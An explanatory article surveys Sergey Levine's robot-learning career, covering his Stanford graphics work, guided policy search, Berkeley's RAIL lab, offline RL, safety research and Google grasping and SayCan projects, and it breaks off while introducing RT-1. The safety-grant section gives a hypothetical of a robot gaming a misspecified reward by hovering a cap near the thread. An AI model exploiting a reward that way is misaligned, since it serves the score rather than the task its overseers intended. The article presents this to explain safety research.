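# Sergey Levine: a career in robot learning, from Stanford to Berkeley and Physical Intelligence

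## How did Levine get from computer graphics to robots that learn?

Sergey Levine is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, where he leads the Robotic AI and Learning lab (RAIL) and works on robots that learn from data and from their own experience. He also co-founded Physical Intelligence, which launched in 2024 to develop general-purpose learned models for robots, according to his RoboBusiness conference biography, *Sergey Levine*. When he started graduate school, he wanted to make better virtual people for films and video games.

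To screw a cap onto a bottle, a robot arm's computer has to turn camera images and joint angles into motor commands many times a second. The rule that does this is called the *policy*. In Levine's work the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output.

In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the arm tries the job repeatedly, and each try is scored by a reward. For example, the reward might be higher the closer the cap is to the thread, and lower for wasted effort. Training then makes high-scoring actions more likely. (Control engineers often write the reward as a cost to minimise, which is equivalent.) In *imitation learning*, a person first steers the arm through the job several times, and training makes the policy copy the recorded actions. *Inverse reinforcement learning* uses such recordings to work out the reward.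 From many examples of someone capping bottles, an algorithm might infer that the cap should end up straight and tight, but that the path of the hand doesn't matter. A robot with a differently shaped arm could then maximise the same reward with different motions.

Trial and error is slow and can cause damage when done on a real robot arm. Copying fails easily because a policy that drifts slightly off the recorded path reaches positions that no recording covers, makes larger mistakes there, and drifts further. In much of his early research, Levine tried to avoid both problems at once.

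### Animated characters at Stanford

Levine earned a bachelor's and a master's degree in computer science at Stanford in 2009 and a doctorate there in 2014, according to L4DC's conference biography *Sergey Levine*. Vladlen Koltun supervised the doctorate. In an interview with Kanjun Qiu for the podcast of the AI company Imbue, Levine explained why his subject changed along the way. By 2009, software could simulate quite well how inanimate objects move. Virtual humans were harder because something had to decide what they did, from where to put their feet on a staircase to how to behave in a soccer match with teammates and opponents. Levine said the bottleneck was "simulating their minds". That made animation a problem of decision-making. The first wave of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) arrived in the same years and offered a way to approach it.

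The switch was gradual. The publication list *Sergey Levine* includes papers in a leading graphics journal in 2011 and 2012, and papers at machine-learning conferences from 2010 onwards. Several of the conference papers, written with Koltun and Zoran Popović, were about inverse reinforcement learning.

The most developed work in that line is *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (Levine and Koltun, 2012). "Inverse optimal control" is another name for inverse reinforcement learning. Most earlier methods assumed that the demonstrator had found the best possible behaviour, or nearly, which people often don't. The paper's example is a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly but follows a poor route to the destination. An algorithm that assumes the route was optimal will infer a strange reward to explain it.

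Levine and Koltun started from an existing model of imperfect experts, in which the probability of a sequence of actions is proportional to exp(*R*), where *R* is the total reward collected along the way. Better sequences are exponentially likelier, but every sequence keeps some chance. Turning "proportional to" into an actual probability means dividing by a sum over all possible sequences, and the work for that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. So they looked only at the neighbourhood of the demonstration. They approximated *R* there by a quadratic function, which makes the sum easy to solve, and arrived at this score for a candidate reward:

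log probability ≈ ½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log |−H| − constant

Here g is the gradient, which measures how much small changes to the actions would raise the total reward, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the reward curves around the path. Near a peak, the first term is zero if no small change would help and negative otherwise. The second term grows as the peak gets sharper. The algorithm therefore looks for a reward that puts the demonstration at a sharp peak. It doesn't matter if there is a higher peak elsewhere, so the driver's bad route does no harm.

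In a simulated navigation task, the new method learned from examples that were only locally optimal and recovered a reward that led to the right behaviour. Two earlier methods did not, however many examples they had. Levine and Koltun then recorded people driving a simulated car in three styles, in sixteen 13-second clips. The reward learned from aggressive driving produced an average speed of 158.1 km/h, against 158.2 for the human. The reward learned from tailgating matched the human's speed less closely, at 97.5 km/h against 115.3, although the simulated car did spend most of its time close behind others. A person still had to supply the features from which the method built the reward, such as speed and distance from the centre of the lane, and the method discarded useful information whenever the demonstrator had found the best route.

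Levine kept using the idea of giving up the global picture for something computable around a single path. It appears in the title of his doctoral thesis, *Motor skill learning with local trajectory methods* (as listed in his later tutorial, *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, 2018), and it is the core of the method that made him well known.

### Guided policy search

A trajectory optimiser is a program that calculates one good motion from one starting point. Given a model of the physics, it can do this quickly, but the motion is of little use once someone moves the bottle. A neural network could in principle handle every bottle position, but the right parameters are hard to find. In *Guided Policy Search*, Levine and Koltun (2013) observed that direct search works poorly for policies with even hundreds of parameters, needs many samples and often gets stuck in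 poor solutions. To address this, they used the optimiser to produce examples that guide the network's training.

The 2013 version used a standard optimiser, differential dynamic programming, to generate these examples. The loop that people now associate with the name came together over the following year. Levine and Koltun (2014), in *Learning Complex Neural Network Policies with Trajectory Optimization*, alternated between fitting the network to the motions and adjusting the motions to the network. For the bottle, in the form that Levine later used on a real robot, it goes like this:

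1. Choose several starting situations, here several positions of the bottle. For each, find a simple controller that gets the cap on from there. At every time step its motor command is a linear function of the exact positions and speeds of arm and bottle, plus a little noise.
2. Run the controllers and record what happens. Train one neural network to give, at every recorded moment, the command that the controller would give. The network receives only what it will have later, such as the camera image.
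3. Optimise the controllers again, now with a penalty for commands that differ from the network's. A motion that the network can't reproduce becomes expensive, even if it works perfectly well by itself.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the network and the controllers behave alike.

Step 3 separates this method from plain copying. Suppose that for two neighbouring bottle positions, one controller approaches from the left and the other from the right. Each works alone, but a network given nearly identical images will tend to output a motion in between and knock the bottle over. The penalty pushes both controllers towards a shared strategy. It also brings the training motions closer to the states the network will visit, which limits the drift that spoils ordinary imitation.

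Guided policy search needs fewer trials because only the small controllers learn from the score. They have a simple mathematical form and are given the location of everything, so a few runs are enough. The network is trained on a correct answer for every time step of every run, which is the kind of training that works best for neural networks. Under plain trial and error, a network with thousands of parameters would have to learn from a score which of its many actions earned it. Guided policy search also never requires a half-trained network to move the real arm.

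According to *Guided Policy Search via Approximate Mirror Descent*, the guarantees hold only if the procedure runs until the network and controllers agree exactly, and in practice people stop after a few rounds.

Levine (2013) used the method to train networks with thousands of parameters to make a simulated body walk. The networks mapped joint angles directly to the torque at each joint. This seems to be the work he described to Qiu as his first in deep learning. He dated it to 2012, slightly before DeepMind's well-known system for playing Atari games, but the paper is from November 2013.

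### Berkeley and the PR2

By his own account, Levine finished his doctorate with "one foot on either side", not well established in either graphics or machine learning. He applied for a postdoctoral position with Pieter Abbeel, who ran a robot learning group at Berkeley, and thought the interview had gone horribly. His audience was distracted because a conference had moved its deadline to that evening, and Abbeel remarked that he didn't want the lab working on "all this, like, animation stuff". A few weeks later, Abbeel phoned and offered him the position.

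In the Stanford work, the optimiser could use the physics equations built into the animation program. This wasn't possible with real robots, because nobody has the exact equations for something like a cap scraping against a bottle's thread. In *Learning Neural Network Policies with Guided Policy Search under Unknown Dynamics*, Levine and Abbeel estimated the physics instead. After each batch of runs, they fitted a separate linear model of the motion at every time step and used these models to improve the controller. The models were valid only near the path just recorded, so they limited how far the new controller's motions could depart from the old one's.

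Levine, Wagener and Abbeel (2015), in *Learning Contact-Rich Manipulation Skills with Guided Policy Search*, applied this method to the PR2, a two-armed research robot. Without demonstrations, it learned to stack toy bricks, thread rings onto a peg, fit wheels to a toy airplane and screw caps on bottles. Each skill took around 20 to 25 trials and about ten minutes to learn, including three or four minutes of robot motion. The controllers also tolerated some error. When the experimenters shifted the target brick by 1 cm, the controllers succeeded in all five attempts, while a planned straight-line motion never succeeded. Each controller was still specific to one situation, and none used a camera.

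In May 2015 Levine won the Best Robotic Manipulation Paper Award at ICRA, the main robotics conference of the engineering society IEEE. The University of Washington's computer science department reported that the prize was for learning controllers for complex manipulation tasks, but did not name the paper. It was probably the one Levine wrote with Wagener and Abbeel, which fits that description best, though he had other manipulation work at the conference that year.

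*End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (Levine, Finn and colleagues, 2015) added the camera. Levine and Chelsea Finn, then a student at Berkeley, contributed equally, and the other two authors were Abbeel and Trevor Darrell, a computer vision researcher. Engineers usually built such robots in modules, with one program to find the bottle and another to plan the motion. The four wanted to know whether a single network, trained as a whole from image to motor command, would do better. Levine told Qiu that they made the design extreme on purpose. They searched the PR2 manual for the lowest level of control the robot offered, so that the result could not be attributed to conventional software.

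Their network had seven layers and about 92,000 parameters, which is tiny by today's standards, but ordinary policy search was known to struggle with just a hundred or so. The first layers picked out 32 visual features and reduced each to a point, its average position in the image. The remaining layers turned those points and the state of the arm into commands for seven joints, twenty times a second. The controllers that taught the network needed the bottle's exact position, so the experimenters had the robot hold the bottle in its left hand and calculate the position from that arm's joints. They covered the left arm with cloth so that the network couldn't use the arm's appearance as a clue.

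The comparison network in the table below had the same architecture, but its vision layers were trained beforehand to locate the object instead of being trained together with the other layers. "New positions" are positions not used in training, and "clutter" means training positions with distracting objects or a changed scene.

| Task | Training trials | New positions: whole network / separate vision | Clutter: whole network / separate vision |
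|---|---|---|---|
| Coat hanger on a rack | 156 | 100% / 87.5% | 100% / 83.3% |
| Block into a shape-sorting cube | 171 | 91.7% / 83.3% | 87.5% / 40% |
| Toy hammer's claw under a nail | 240 | 86.7% / 75% | 78.3% / 53.3% |
| Cap on a bottle | 288 | 83.3% / 58.3% | 62.5% / 27.5% |

The whole network did better in every comparison, though some of the tests were small. With the bottle at new positions, it succeeded in 10 of 12 attempts, against 7 of 12. The evidence from the tests with clutter is stronger, with 25 successes in 40 attempts on the bottle task, against 11 in 40. A fully modular version, which passed only an estimated position to the motor layers, failed every time on the cube. Its estimates were off by about a centimetre, and several of the tasks allow only a few millimetres of error.

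Levine's explanation is that joint training lets the system learn which errors it can tolerate. A robot pushing a block down into a hole doesn't need a precise estimate of the hole's height, because it will keep pushing anyway, but a sideways error ruins the attempt. A vision module trained only to report positions can't learn that difference.

Each policy took three to four hours to train, including only about 15 minutes of trials on the robot. But each policy did only one job, and Levine and colleagues reported that the policies performed poorly when the background changed drastically or something partly hid the object. The left-hand method also would not work for objects that move freely. In the interview, Levine called this the first deep reinforcement learning paper on real-world manipulation from images. He said that robotics reviewers rejected it many times because relying so heavily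 on neural networks was "a little bit of a taboo".

Levine also worked with another of Abbeel's students, John Schulman, who had been extending geometry-based methods to ropes and cloth for jobs such as folding laundry. They decided to abandon those methods and learn everything with neural networks. One result was *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), by Schulman, Levine, Abbeel, Michael Jordan and Philipp Moritz. This reinforcement learning algorithm has no teaching controllers. It improves the network directly, but limits how much the policy may change in one update so that a single bad batch of data can't ruin it. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that the theory behind the algorithm guarantees steady improvement, and that the practical version approximates that theory. The limit resembles the one that Levine and Abbeel had put on their controllers. It is hard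 to tell how much of the algorithm is Levine's. He is the second author, and he told Qiu only that "we did some algorithms work there". He credited Schulman with its successor, PPO, which he called the most widely used reinforcement learning method.

### Washington or Berkeley

Two universities appointed Levine within about a year. In May 2015, in the week after the ICRA prize, the University of Washington's computer science and engineering department (UW CSE) announced that he would join its faculty. A later university notice, *Welcome new UW robotics faculty!*, gave his start date as spring 2016. He joined the Berkeley faculty in fall 2016, according to L4DC.

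It is unclear whether he ever took up the Washington post. The university's two notices mention his arrival only as a future event. The biographies by L4DC and RoboBusiness don't mention Washington, and neither does Google Research's *Sergey Levine*, which says he joined Google in 2015 (he worked there part-time) and then mentions only Berkeley. If he started in Seattle on schedule, he stayed for a few months at most.

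## What has the Berkeley lab produced, and who came out of it?

Levine started RAIL after joining the Berkeley faculty in 2016. The group belongs to Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research (BAIR), which brings together the university's AI labs. L4DC describes his subject as "machine learning for decision making and control", with applications including robots and autonomous vehicles. He also teaches a deep reinforcement learning course, and anyone can watch the lectures online.

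Levine's exact rank is unclear. CITRIS, a University of California technology institute where he is an investigator, calls him an associate professor in an undated article about robot experiments from 2024. Other sources call him a "professor", but that word is also used for associate professors.

Levine's earlier robots needed a new network and a few hundred trials for each task. Much of the lab's best-known work is on getting robots to learn new tasks with fewer trials, or none.

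### Getting more out of each trial

Chelsea Finn, by then a doctoral student of Levine and Abbeel, looked for a way to make experience with old tasks speed up the next one. The three published their answer, MAML, in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017). Neural networks learn in gradient steps, small changes to the parameters that reduce an error called the loss. Ordinary training on many tasks looks for parameters with a low average loss. MAML looks for parameters that will have a low loss after one or a few further steps on a particular task. For each practice task *i*, it calculates

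θᵢ′ = θ − η∇Lᵢ(θ)

where θ is the shared starting point, Lᵢ is the loss on that task and η is the size of the step. It then adjusts θ to reduce the sum of the losses Lᵢ(θᵢ′), measured after the step. This involves taking a gradient through a gradient, which standard software can do.

A made-up network with a single parameter illustrates the difference. Suppose task A has the loss ½θ², which is lowest at θ = 0, and task B has the much flatter loss 0.05(θ − 10)², which is lowest at θ = 10. The average loss is lowest at about θ = 0.9. From there, one gradient step with a learning rate of 1 solves task A, but on task B it only moves the parameter to 1.8. MAML would start at 10. Task B needs no change there, and task A's loss is steep enough that one step takes the parameter to 0.

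The method is called "model-agnostic" because it works with any model that learns by gradient steps. Finn based her 2018 thesis, *Learning to Learn with Gradients*, on the idea. Levine still works on quick adaptation, now mostly with robot foundation models, which rely on far more training data.

Tuomas Haarnoja worked on a different source of waste, discarded data. Trust region policy optimization, which Levine had developed with Schulman, learns only from the current policy's actions, so it has to throw its data away after each update. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) presented an algorithm that can reuse old data and needs less tuning. One network, the critic, estimates the Q-value, which is how much reward will follow if the robot takes a given action in a given situation. A second network, the actor, is the policy and learns to choose actions that the critic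 rates highly. The critic can learn from any recorded action, even one that a much earlier version of the policy chose.

The "soft" part is the objective. The policy maximises the expected sum, over all time steps, of

r(s, a) + αH(π(· | s))

Here r(s, a) is the reward for action *a* in situation *s*, and π(· | s) is the policy's set of probabilities for choosing each action in that situation. H is the entropy of those probabilities, a measure of randomness that is zero when the policy always chooses the same action. The weight α sets how much randomness counts relative to reward. With α = 0, this is ordinary reinforcement learning.

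The best policy under this objective picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α). If one grip on a bottle has a value of 10 and another a value of 9, then with α = 1 the robot uses the better grip 73% of the time. With α = 0.1, it does so more than 99.99% of the time. Levine and Koltun used the same exponential formula in 2012 to describe imperfect human experts.

Because of the entropy term, the robot keeps trying alternatives that look almost as good. A follow-up paper, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), gives stability and exploration as the reasons for including the term. Haarnoja and colleagues reported that soft actor-critic scored higher than earlier methods on a range of simulated control tasks. Unlike other algorithms that reuse data, it also gave very similar results when they repeated the training with different random seeds. Soft actor-critic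 became a standard component in the lab's later work.

### Learning from recordings alone

Soft actor-critic still needs a robot that keeps practising. Offline RL looks for the best policy it can find from a fixed set of recordings, with no new trials. Unlike imitation learning, it can in principle do better than whoever made the recordings, by combining the good parts of different attempts.

Soft actor-critic fails badly when trained only on recordings. One standard test uses recordings of an expert policy that makes a simulated two-legged "cheetah" run, with results scaled so that 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert level. Soft actor-critic scored −1.9, while copying the recorded actions scored 107. In *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) traced such failures to actions that never occur in the data.

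In this example, a robot has a cap already on the thread and can take one of three actions. The last two columns are calculated from the method's formula, and the other numbers are invented.

| Action | Share of recordings | True value | First estimate | Push from penalty | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn slowly | 80% | 5 | 5 | up 0.75 | about 5.0 |
| Turn fast | 20% | 4 | 4 | up 0.18 | about 3.8 |
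| Yank sideways | 0% | 0 | 8 | down 0.94 | far below the others |

The critic has to output some value for the yank, though no recording shows what it should be. Here it happens to be 8, so the policy chooses to yank. Even if the critic's errors were as often too low as too high, a policy that picks the action with the highest estimate would keep finding the ones that are too high. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot would yank the cap, get nothing, and the estimate would drop. Offline, the error stays, and it spreads to earlier steps because the critic calculates the value of each step from the value of the next one. If later rewards count for 0.9 as much per step, the step before this choice gets a value of 7.2 instead of 4.5.

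Conservative Q-learning adds a penalty to the critic's loss:

β × (log Σₐ exp Q(a) − average Q of the recorded actions)

The first term is close to the highest Q-value among all actions, recorded or not, and β sets the penalty's strength. To reduce the penalty, training pushes down the highest estimates and pushes up those for recorded actions. The table shows the first push for β = 1. The critic's ordinary loss then keeps the estimates for the two turning actions close to their recorded results. Nothing counters the downward push on the estimate for the yank, so it keeps falling and the policy goes back to turning slowly.

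Kumar and colleagues proved that a strong enough penalty will, with high probability, keep the critic's average estimate for the policy's actions at or below their true value. Estimates for single actions can still be too high. The method adds about 20 lines of code to soft actor-critic.

In simulated tests, it helped most when the recordings mixed good and bad behaviour. On a mixture of random and expert data for a one-legged hopper, it scored 110.5, and no other method scored above 11.1. On data from a single policy, it was often only about as good as the best earlier method. Kumar and colleagues also wrote that it was the only method to beat copying on tasks with a 24-joint robotic hand. That holds for most of these tasks, but many of the winning scores were very low, such as 4.4 against 1.5 for hammering a nail. On one set of pen-turning data, copying scored higher, 56.9 to 40.3.

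A critic that is too pessimistic can also steer the policy away from good actions. Researchers are still working on this problem. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, update the critic from several recorded steps at a time, which keeps its estimates closer to the actual returns of the recorded behaviour. They report less excess pessimism and better scores than methods that use one step at a time.

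### A person with a 3D mouse

The lab's strongest results on real robots combine recordings with practice and human help. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, built a system called HIL-SERL, and the journal *Science Robotics* published the study in August 2025. For most of the tasks, training went like this:

1. An operator steers the robot for about five minutes to collect some 200 examples of the finished job and 1,000 of anything else. A classifier learns to tell them apart from camera images. The robot's reward is 1 when the classifier detects success and 0 otherwise.
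2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations.
3. The robot practises. When it gets stuck or heads for trouble, the operator takes over briefly with a 3D mouse and then lets go.
4. Meanwhile, a descendant of soft actor-critic trains the policy. Half of each batch of data comes from the demonstrations and corrections, and half from the practice session.

The operator steps in often at first and eventually not at all. For comparison, Luo and colleagues trained policies by imitation, using the same number of practice runs and roughly as many corrections. The table below shows six of the twelve individual tasks, with 100 test attempts for each policy.

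| Task | Training time | Success: imitation / HIL-SERL | Seconds per attempt: imitation / HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip a USB cable into place | 1.25 h | 95% / 100% | 7.2 / 4.2 |
| Fit a car dashboard panel with two arms | 2 h | 41% / 100% | 20.3 / 8.8 |
| Put the top on an IKEA shelf | 1 h | 35% / 100% | 8.9 / 2.4 |
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% / 100% | 8.3 / 4.8 |
| Whip one block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 h | 8% / 100% | not given |
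| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 h | 2% / 100% | 9.1 / 7.2 |

HIL-SERL succeeded in every attempt on all twelve tasks, while imitation learning averaged a 49.7% success rate. For the Jenga task and for flipping an object in a pan, the imitation policies learned from demonstrations only, because corrections during the motion are impractical. The robots trained with HIL-SERL also became faster than the people who taught them, because their training gave less weight to later rewards, an incentive for speed that imitation learning lacks.

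A robot that succeeds 100 times in a row could still have a failure rate of up to about 3%, which would matter on an assembly line. The "1 to 2.5 hours" of training in the study's summary excludes the timing belt. Each policy does only one job, so Luo and colleagues linked three policies with scripted motions to assemble the whole shelf. This worked in 10 of 10 attempts, compared with 1 of 10 for imitation.

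In further tests on three tasks, the robot never succeeded when the operator provided neither demonstrations nor corrections. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it always flipped the object in the pan, inserted the memory card 48% of the time and never completed the dashboard task. Corrections seem to matter most when the robot has to keep reacting to what it sees.

### The safety grant

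In 2017 Levine took on a project about objective misspecification with Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor who studies how AI systems can work with people. An objective is misspecified when the reward doesn't match the intended task, so a robot can get very good at the wrong thing. For example, if the reward for capping a bottle depends only on how close the cap is to the thread, a robot could collect it indefinitely by holding the cap just above the bottle.

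Open Philanthropy recommended two gifts to Berkeley in October 2017, totalling $1,450,016, for four years of research, according to its *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research*. Levine and Dragan would each spend about 20% of their time on the project, with help from four graduate students. They planned to start by studying how misspecified objectives make robots behave badly, whether subtly or obviously, but were free to change direction.

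Open Philanthropy wanted to encourage leading researchers to work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, and so create a path into the field for younger researchers. It also wanted to support technical progress and help the field grow.

Levine co-wrote two papers in these years that deal closely with such problems, although neither credits the grant. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) is about safe exploration, meaning learning by trial and error without doing irreversible damage. It proposes that a robot should take only actions it knows how to undo. Benjamin Eysenbach did the research in a residency programme at Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups.

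The robot learns a forward policy, which attempts the task, and a reset policy, which then puts everything back as it was. Before each forward action, the program checks the reset policy's Q-value for that action. If the value is below a threshold, the robot skips the action and the reset policy takes over. When a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, the Q-value is roughly the probability that a reset will succeed, so a threshold of 0.4 blocks actions that leave less than about a 40% chance of resetting. As the reset policy improves, more actions pass and the robot can explore further.

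In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of resets a person would have to do by 78%, and learning took no more steps. In a simulated pushing task, the method learned more slowly than the usual approach but reached the same reward with half the manual resets. A simulated cheetah running on a cliff needed less than a tenth as many manual resets and earned a higher reward, probably because it spent less time lying at the bottom of the cliff.

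All of this happened in simulation, where the program can check exactly whether a reset has worked, while a real robot would have to judge that from its sensors. The method also can't recognise a danger until the robot has run into it or something similar. It treats every manual reset as equally bad, whether the robot has pushed a block out of reach or broken a glass.

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) introduced ReQueST, a method for learning about some dangers without running into them. It learns the reward by asking a person about situations it has made up. Siddharth Reddy did this work as an intern at DeepMind, with Levine, Dragan and two DeepMind researchers, Shane Legg and Jan Leike.

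First, the program trains a model of how the environment behaves, using recorded random actions. It uses this model to generate short imaginary sequences of behaviour. The person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and several neural networks, which together form the reward model, learn to predict the labels. The program then generates new sequences for the person to label, and this repeats until the person is satisfied with the predictions. The robot, or another AI system, starts to act on the learned reward only after that.

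ReQueST composes four kinds of sequence:

- ones on which the networks disagree most, because a label will teach them the most there;
- ones with the highest predicted reward, which expose behaviour that the model wrongly considers good;
- ones with the lowest predicted reward, which supply examples of unsafe states;
- ones that differ most from everything the person has labelled so far.

The second kind directly checks for misspecification. In one test, a simulated agent had to reach a goal region on a square map and avoid a trap. It had seen good states up and to the right of its starting point, so the reward model predicted that states further in that direction would be even better. ReQueST therefore queried the top right corner, found that it was neutral, and corrected the model before the agent acted on it.

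The final test started the agent in that corner, with the trap between it and the goal. ReQueST's reward model recognised all the unsafe states, and the agent never entered the trap. Methods limited to queries about states the agent had visited didn't learn about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. But Reddy and colleagues had designed the task to produce this result. When they tested the agents from the original starting point, ReQueST did no better than the other methods, and sometimes worse. ReQueST did outperform them in a car-racing game, which was a fairer test because the conditions were the same in training and testing.

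In all of these experiments, a program that knew the right labels stood in for the person. It is much less certain that people could reliably judge imaginary scenes, especially when the scenes look odd or the consequences take a long time to appear. The random actions at the start can also be dangerous, though Reddy and colleagues suggest using recordings of safe expert behaviour instead.

### Former students and honours

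Finn received her doctorate in 2018 and is now an assistant professor at Stanford. She co-founded Physical Intelligence with Levine. Abhishek Gupta, another doctoral student of Levine and Abbeel, was a postdoc at MIT and then became an assistant professor at the University of Washington, where his lab works on robots that learn in homes and offices. The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *RAS 2025 ICRA Brochure* lists him as a winner of the society's early academic career award for his work on reinforcement learning with real robots.

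*MIT Technology Review* named Levine one of its Innovators Under 35 in 2016, the year after his ICRA prize. In January 2025, President Biden gave him the Presidential Early Career Award for Scientists and Engineers, which CITRIS describes as the US government's highest honour for early-career scientists and engineers. Two other Berkeley engineering professors, Grace Gu and Grace O'Connell, received it at the same time. The citation published by the National Science Foundation is worded generally, praising "groundbreaking research at the frontiers of science and technology" without mentioning robots.

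## What did Levine do at Google, and how did it lead to general-purpose robot models?

Levine kept his part-time job at Google after he became a professor at Berkeley. It is unclear when he left. His Google Research biography gives no end date, but a December 2022 paper still places him in the company's robotics group.

Levine worked with some of his Google colleagues for years. Karol Hausman had co-written with him by 2020, and Brian Ichter wrote with him about planning with a robot's existing skills. Hausman, Ichter and Quan Vuong were also his co-authors on the papers by large teams described below.

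His Berkeley robots had learned from a few hundred trials each. Google had enough robots to collect hundreds of thousands.

### Fourteen arms and bins of objects

For *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning*, Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016) ran between 6 and 14 robot arms at a time and collected more than 800,000 grasp attempts in two months. Each arm had a two-finger gripper, a camera looking over its shoulder and a metal bin of household and office objects. People only switched the system on and swapped the objects. The system automatically counted a grasp as successful if the fingers stopped more than 1 cm apart, since they were then probably holding something. To detect thin objects, it also compared pictures of the bin from before and after the robot dropped whatever it held.

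The network receives the current camera image, an earlier image without the gripper in it, and a possible movement. It outputs the probability that the gripper will hold something if it makes that movement and then closes. A grasp attempt that takes ten steps provides ten training examples. Each example pairs the image from one step with the movement from the gripper's position at that step to where it finally closed, and with whether the gripper held something.

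To pick something up, the robot repeats this procedure two to five times a second:

1. Generate 64 possible movements at random and predict the chance of success for each.
2. Keep the best six and generate 64 new ones like them. After three rounds, take the best movement.
3. Compare it with closing the gripper on the spot. If closing now has more than 90% of the best movement's predicted chance, close. If it has half or less, raise the gripper and move over the other objects. Otherwise, make the movement.

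The robot can therefore correct an error in one movement with its next movement, and nobody has to measure the camera's exact position relative to the arm.

The table gives failure rates on objects the robots had never handled in training. The "look once" system used the same network and training data, but chose a grasp from one image and moved there without looking again.

| Method | 100 attempts, objects put back | First 10 attempts, objects removed | First 30 attempts, objects removed |
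|---|---|---|---|
| Random movements | 69% | 67.5% | 72.5% |
| Hand-designed system with a depth camera | 35% | 32.5% | 50.8% |
| Look once, then move | 43% | 27.5% | 33.7% |
| Continuous correction | 20% | 10% | 17.5% |

The robots failed much less often when trained on more data. After training on roughly the first eighth of the recordings, they failed in 47.5% of the 30 attempts, compared with 25% after training on the first half. The later recordings were also better, because by then the robots were succeeding more often and taking more steps per grasp, so quantity probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. The robots trained only on flat surfaces with one type of gripper, and Levine and colleagues didn't expect the system to work on shelves or with very different grippers.

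### What reinforcement learning added

The 2016 network treats a detour as equivalent to moving straight to the end point. This approximation is usually close enough, but it does not account for movements meant to change the scene, such as pushing an object away from its neighbours before grasping it.

*QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) removed this limitation with reinforcement learning. Its network estimates the Q-value of the next small action, which can be moving, turning, opening or closing the gripper, or stopping. The reward is 1 for lifting an object and 0 for failing, minus 0.05 for each step. The value of each action depends on the best value available after it, so a push gets credit for the grasp it makes possible.

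In a simplified example with invented numbers, a block is wedged between others, and grasping it would work 20% of the time now but 90% of the time after a push. If the push carries a penalty of 0.05 and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, pushing has a value of −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.76, against 0.2 for grasping at once, so the robot pushes first. The real robots learned to separate blocks, to knock over a ketchup bottle that was hard to pick up while upright, and to try again when an object slipped.

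Kalashnikov and colleagues thought actor-critic pairs were too unstable to train at this scale, so they kept only the critic and searched for the action with the highest critic score, using nearly the same sampling procedure as in 2016.

Seven robots collected 580,000 grasps over four months, or about 800 robot hours. The policy trained on these recordings alone, an early case of offline RL, and picked up unseen objects in 87% of attempts. Another 28,000 grasps, made by the policy as it trained, raised that to 96%. Kalashnikov and colleagues thought the new grasps probably corrected estimates that were too optimistic, the same problem that conservative Q-learning later addressed. The 2016 method reached 78% in this test, although it had more grasps to learn from.

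QT-Opt's advantage was smaller when a robot had to empty a bin of 28 objects. In 30 attempts it succeeded 76% of the time, against 72% for the older method, because the last objects were usually tiny and often stuck in a corner. Levine is the last of the paper's eleven authors, with affiliations at both Google Brain and Berkeley.

### Asking a language model what to do next

QT-Opt did one task very well. A household robot also has to work out which of many tasks to do, and someone who asks for help with a spilled drink won't list the steps. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, can often list them, but they might suggest using a vacuum cleaner that the robot doesn't have.

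Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) introduced SayCan in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*. SayCan uses a language model to score how likely each skill in a fixed set is to be the next step. It multiplies each score by an estimate of the robot's chance of completing that skill from its current state, and the robot carries out the skill with the highest product.

Suppose someone has spilled a drink and the sponge is out of sight. These numbers are invented:

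| Possible step | Language model's score | Chance of completing it now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Find an apple | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 |
| Done | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 |

The language model alone would rank picking up a sponge highest even though no sponge is there. The second factor lowers that score, so the robot looks for a sponge first. The program then adds "find a sponge" to the text and scores every skill again. With the sponge now in view, the chance of picking it up rises to perhaps 0.8, so the robot does that next. The loop ends when "done" has the highest product.

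As in *Leave no Trace*, a Q-value can serve as the estimate of success. In practice, only the estimates for picking things up came from reinforcement learning. For going somewhere, the team based the estimate on distance, and they assumed that putting an object down always succeeds.

Ahn and colleagues tested 101 instructions with a wheeled, one-armed robot. In a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct plan for 84% of them and the robot completed 74%. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the estimates of success, the language model planned only 67% correctly. The robot completed only 47% of the long tasks, and it often failed because the language model ended the plan too early.

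Replacing PaLM with a weaker language model, FLAN, cut the share of instructions the robot completed from 74% to 61%. This suggested that robots could improve as language models did. But the robot could still use only a fixed list of skills, and Ahn and colleagues called the range of those skills the main bottleneck.

The paper has dozens of authors. According to its contribution statement, Ichter started and led the work on the algorithm, and Hausman co-led the project. Levine advised, helped set the direction and develop SayCan, and wrote parts of the paper.

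### One policy for hundreds of instructions

In *RT-1*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked on the robots' skills. They trained a single policy to imitate about 130,000 demonstrations, which people had recorded with 13 robots over 17 months. The demonstrations covered 744 instructions, such as "place water bottle upright".

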